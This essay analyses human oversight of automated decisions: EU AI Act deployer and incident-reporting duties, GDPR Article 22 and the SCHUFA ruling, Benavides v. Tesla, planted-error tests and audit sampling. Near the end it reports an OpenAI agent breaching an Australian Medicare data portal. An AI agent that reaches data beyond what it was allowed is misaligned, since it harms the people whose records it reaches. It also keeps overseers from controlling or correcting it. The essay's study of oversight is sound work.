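Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, deployers must tell those people it is being used.

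The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that deployers control many of the conditions that make oversight effective, including how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of a bias that the deployer's working conditions can therefore make worse. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so a competent, trained and authorized overseer could have only 15 seconds for each decision and miss most errors.

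When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects the evidence that outside investigators need, because repairing a fault may also erase traces of it.

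### Delays and exemptions

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

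The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 73 is in a later chapter, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and the sections that define them do not yet apply, so it probably has little practical effect before the new dates.

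The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A recruitment tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

Two Asian laws that took effect in 2026 also call for human oversight. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to provide for human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence makes human control a general principle.

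### When a person's part is too small to count

How much a person is involved in a decision can also determine whether it is lawful. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organizations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person affected has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the restriction applies only to decisions based "solely" on automation, organizations have a reason to add a person at the end of the process, even one who does very little.

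The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

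Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the credit score itself. Automated processing produced the score, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

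The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the explanation that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender could not have provided it either, because it generally does not know how the agency arrives at a score.

The ruling does not set a minimum level of human involvement. The judges considered the score's influence, not what a bank employee did with it. According to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), they relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. They left that court to decide whether German law authorized the scoring. Still, a company cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by having someone sign off on a score that nearly always determines the decision.

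How often people follow a machine is a poor measure of whether they exercise judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an outside audit of Viogén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed 95% of the software's recommendations. As with approval rates for AI agents' commands, this figure alone does not show whether the officers rejected the right recommendations.

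In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence of the person intervening, as well as numerical measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organizations should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. It offers this as practical advice rather than a legal interpretation.

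Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would make it weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it is not yet law.

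### Dividing the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

A court that awards damages can divide responsibility between a person and the maker of a machine. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on. He bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

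In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the website Electrek. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $130 million.

The jury attributed most of the fault to the driver and the rest to Tesla. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. A company's percentage of fault is also a poor guide to how much it ends up paying. Punitive damages, which the jury imposed only on Tesla, made up more than 80% of what Tesla was ordered to pay.

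The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law. A bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such driving systems stalled in the Florida Senate in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

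Liability can also encourage innovation. A carmaker can build a system that checks whether the driver is watching the road, and it has less reason to do so if the driver is always fully liable for a crash caused by looking away. One verdict is not enough to establish whether liability encourages innovation more than it discourages it, but carmakers can learn from the verdict that a driver's obvious mistake may not protect them.

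### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" alludes to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, which protects the system's reputation. The operator is the most visible person involved and usually the last who could have prevented the harm. Technical diagnosis can shift blame in the same way, since some rules for tracing AI agents' failures attribute a failure to the checker who missed an error.

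The EDPS applies the idea to everyday oversight. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures did not help the controller act in time. Blaming one person can end the inquiry before anyone examines the training, screen design or staffing, and leave the next controller working under the same conditions.

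Some operators are negligent, and blaming the system could become an excuse for all of them. The four conditions for effective oversight help to separate the cases. An operator who could see the danger, had time to stop it and chose not to is responsible for the result, but an operator whose stop button was disconnected is not. Many cases fall in between. A driver who looks for a phone, for example, does not see the hazard but could have. The driver is at fault for looking away, and the manufacturer may also be at fault for a design that made looking away seem safe.

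### Do oversight rules legitimize flawed tools?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, although research suggests that they mostly cannot. In his view, the policies then do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, because a person is supposedly there to correct it, and by shifting responsibility from the officials who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

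Robodebt, an automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments in Australia, fits this description. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override its results and understood enough to do so, but management told them to put throughput before accuracy. Another example is the UK's 2020 exam grading, in which the exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

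Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision to use one and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. The EDPS takes a similar view of systems that are scientifically unreliable or conflict with fundamental rights. It wants regulators to prohibit unlawful systems and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment.

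Proving that oversight works takes a lot of data. To measure a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, an agency needs about 96 errors. If the algorithm errs 2% of the time, the agency needs about 4,800 cases to find that many, and someone has to establish the right answer in each case. An agency that cannot test its oversight has little basis for relying on it. Testing could delay useful tools, especially in small agencies, but agencies could reduce the delay by pooling their results or planting errors in a trial.

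Another objection is that a tool can be worth using even if its overseers catch few errors. The Swedish screening trial, for instance, showed a benefit from AI support without measuring how often people caught the AI's errors. An agency could therefore meet Green's demand for evidence by showing either that the overseers catch errors or that the whole arrangement does better than the existing one. In the second case, however, it should not present the overseer as the main protection against the tool's errors.

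*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that testing should continue once the system is in use. Without continuous and rigorous assessment, human oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off. This concern is reasonable because how often people catch the machine's errors varies with experience, workload and the machine's reliability.

### Meaningful human control

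Some philosophers think that the law concentrates too much on the person at the controls. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates on autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a general definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
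- **Tracing:** at least one person who helped design or operate the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, having a person at the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. The Uber test car failed the tracking condition because its software did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A more attentive driver might have prevented the death, but the car would still have failed the condition. The tracing condition leads to engineers and managers as well as the operator, so it counteracts the tendency Elish describes.

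The account is harder to apply than the AI Act's list because it gives no way to measure either condition, and people can disagree about whose reasons a system should respond to. A welfare system might respond closely to a minister's wish to save money but not to a claimant's hardship. The tracing condition can also be too easy to satisfy in a large organization, where one engineer may understand the system but have no power to change it. Sterz and colleagues avoid that problem by requiring the same overseer to have both power and knowledge.

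### Different roles for the human

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role that person should play. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, bear the liability, or slow the process down. Some roles have little to do with accuracy, such as preserving a job or helping users deal with the system.

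Each role requires different working conditions. Suppose an agency uses software to decide on disability benefits. An official whose role is to correct errors needs the medical file, the right expertise and enough time. One whose role is to hear claimants needs to meet them and be able to explain the decision. An official whose only role is to bear liability needs only to sign the decision, and is therefore in a moral crumple zone.

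This also answers part of Green's criticism. A hearing before a person may be valuable to a claimant even if that person rarely changes the outcome, so a low catch rate alone does not show that the role is pointless. But an agency cannot defend such a hearing by claiming that it prevents errors. It should also expect conflicts between roles, because an official who slows down to listen will decide fewer cases and other claimants will wait longer.

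Crootof and colleagues also warn against assuming that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. The EDPS reports their argument that a hybrid system may combine the slowness and bias of people with the speed and inflexibility of machines. In experiments, human-machine teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which supports this warning.

### A named accountable person

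A third response to shared failure is to name one person who answers for the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, who the reviewer can escalate it to, and what happened when the AI behaved abnormally. IAPP does not consider an organizational chart evidence of oversight.

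The case for naming one person to answer for a system is that departments otherwise pass the blame to one another. The developer says the user should have checked, the user says the software was approved, and the manager who approved it relied on the developer. People harmed by a decision also need someone they can hold responsible. A manager who has to answer for the system has a reason to ask about its failures before a regulator does.

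The main danger, as Elish's argument suggests, is that a company will name the most junior person in the chain as the accountable person. To avoid this, the accountable person should control what makes oversight succeed or fail, such as staffing, time per case and the decision to suspend the system. An individual radiologist controls none of these, but a medical director may control them all. The radiologist is still responsible for reading the scan carefully.

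The manager should not be the only one held responsible. A hospital director cannot repair a fault in the vendor's software, and holding the director responsible should not release the vendor from responsibility. In Benavides, the jury could consider the manufacturer and the driver separately because both had contributed to the crash. A contract that moves all the blame to the deployer would remove the provider's incentive to fix the product.

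### Recording what the overseer saw

To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator has to know what the overseer could see and do at the time. The logs that the AI Act requires deployers to keep are those that the system generates automatically. They may show that it recommended refusing a loan and that an employee accepted this 20 seconds later, but not whether the screen displayed the applicant's corrected income. A useful decision record would include:

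1. the machine's output, the version of the software and any confidence score
2. the information and warnings on the overseer's screen
3. the time the case arrived and the time of the decision
4. the actions available, such as overriding, pausing or asking a colleague
5. the decision and the reason for it
6. the outcome, once somebody knows it

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions to make decisions traceable to their grounds and to record and analyze every override. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not establish compliance with the law.

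Recording only overrides would leave out the errors that overseers accept, and could add to them. DLA Piper notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it, which in busy workplaces can turn a recommendation into the decision. An organization could correct this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. This would take time, but auditors could then compare those acceptances with the overrides.

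Detailed records raise privacy problems because they contain personal data about the people affected and let managers monitor everything the overseer does. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. An organization also has to decide who may use the records for discipline, because overseers who expect punishment for each mistake may write reasons that protect themselves instead of explaining what they thought.

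### Authority to stop

An overseer who sees a problem also needs permission to act on it. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, a manufacturing term for a worker's right to halt production. Operators should be able to pause the whole system without risking reprisals if they suspect a fault that affects many cases. Knight Capital had no procedure for such a pause when its trading system failed.

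People with formal authority to intervene may not use it if they expect their employer to disapprove. The EDPS describes research for the European Commission in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They followed recommendations no more readily when the system was designed to reduce bias. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. Such overseers would probably use a stop button more often to protect the company than to protect an applicant.

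Organizations can make stopping an automated system less disruptive by deciding beforehand how work will continue without it. A hospital that loses its detection software can return to reading scans in order of arrival. A benefits agency that stops its software may leave people without money, so it needs staff who can process urgent claims by hand. DLA Piper recommends that the contract with the provider specify who can pause a system and how quickly.

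The EDPS says that if a system needs people to intervene often to avoid harm, the organization should not put it into use until the underlying problem is fixed. Herrmann likewise argues that repeated, similar interventions call for a change in the design.

### Planted-error tests

An organization can plant errors to test how many its overseers catch, which records of their actions alone don't show. For example, airports use Threat Image Projection to add fictitious weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert and identify who needs training.

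The EDPS gives no detection rates to show that planting targets makes screeners better at finding real weapons. The experiments by Becker and colleagues support the idea mainly for targets that resemble the planted ones. An airport that plants guns can therefore learn how well its staff find guns, but much less about how well they would find an unfamiliar device. For AI oversight, planted errors should resemble the machine's actual failures and change as those failures change.

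A test of this kind works as follows:

1. Specialists choose errors that the machine has made or could plausibly make, and agree on the right answers.
2. The organization mixes them into ordinary work, along with correct outputs that look odd.
3. Overseers handle all the cases in the usual way.
4. The system withdraws each planted case before it can affect anyone.
5. The organization calculates the catch rate from the errors and the false override rate from the correct outputs.

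The odd but correct outputs serve the same purpose as the surprising true statements that Peh and colleagues recommend. The fourth step is easier in some settings than others. Anthropic could replace the text of a request with a dangerous-looking command that did nothing. In a hospital, a false mark on a real scan could delay treatment if it were not withdrawn, so old or artificial cases are safer. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where this neither affects individuals nor impairs the operators' performance, and measuring both accuracy and speed.

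Measuring one person's detection rate reliably takes many planted errors. Someone who catches eight out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. An employer who disciplined people after ten planted errors would often punish them for bad luck. Combining a whole team's results gives a reliable figure much sooner, and the organization also needs the team's rate to decide whether the oversight works.

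Planting errors may also make overseers more vigilant. If a machine errs in 2% of cases and the organization plants errors in another 2%, overseers encounter twice as many errors. The extra vigilance is a benefit if the planting is permanent, but a week-long test will probably overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

### A second reviewer

Another common safeguard is to have a second person check the same decision. The AI Act requires this for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

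The earlier example of an overseer with a 50% catch rate and a 3% false override rate shows what a second reviewer can add. Suppose 100 of 1,000 identifications are wrong, two such reviewers judge independently, and either can block an identification.

| Result per 1,000 identifications | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications that pass | 50 | 25 |
| Right identifications that reviewers block | 27 | 53 |
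| Total errors | 77 | 78 |

The second reviewer halves wrong identifications but hardly changes the total number of errors. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong identification does more harm than blocking a correct one. This is likely when the wrong identification leads to an arrest, but the exception for policing removes the protection in some of the cases where it would matter most.

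The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved, or both find the same cases difficult, the benefit shrinks. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, which gives the second person time to reflect on the first decision, from parallel review, where neither knows the other's answer. Parallel review keeps their judgments more independent. In either form, an organization needs a procedure for handling disagreements, and the EDPS recommends recording how often they occur.

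### Monitoring across many cases

Auditors can look for patterns that no single overseer would notice. The EDPS checklist suggests analyzing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. A sample like this usually includes common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a system makes five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one. With 50 errors, the chance is over 99%, but the auditor still has to recognize the error.

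Sampling also comes too late for the people in the sample, since the decisions have already taken effect, and it does nothing for those outside it. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the machine's confidence is low. To catch errors the machine makes with high confidence, an organization should also check a random sample of the rest. Appeals and complaints add cases that neither method selected, although they cover only errors that people notice and have the energy to contest.

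An auditor who depends on the organization may not want to find problems. The EDPS draws on Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organizations would have to justify each system in a report, rotate its supervisors, involve several people in decisions and publish test results. Those affected could go to court. Laux acknowledges that these measures would not remove the risks, and the EDPS adds that they may not work where the organization's own norms are biased.

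The checklist also calls for investigating the root causes of each failure and reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes. The review matters because an update may make a training course or a measured catch rate out of date.

### Telling others about a failure

Outsiders can investigate a failure only if they know about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

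For about three months, the government could not check for itself what the agent had accessed, look for similar access elsewhere or decide whether to warn anyone. Evidence can also disappear during such a delay. If both sides had kept their logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum, about half of that time would have passed before the government knew to look.

A deadline like the one in Article 73 would have required the company to report the breach within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But Article 73 might not have covered this case even in the EU, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent may not be one. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance on incident reports, lists early detection of risks and accountability as aims of the reporting duty. Both depend on someone recognizing the incident. Because the 15 days start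 only when the company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly may have less to report than one that monitors them well, so regulators also need to check how companies look for incidents.
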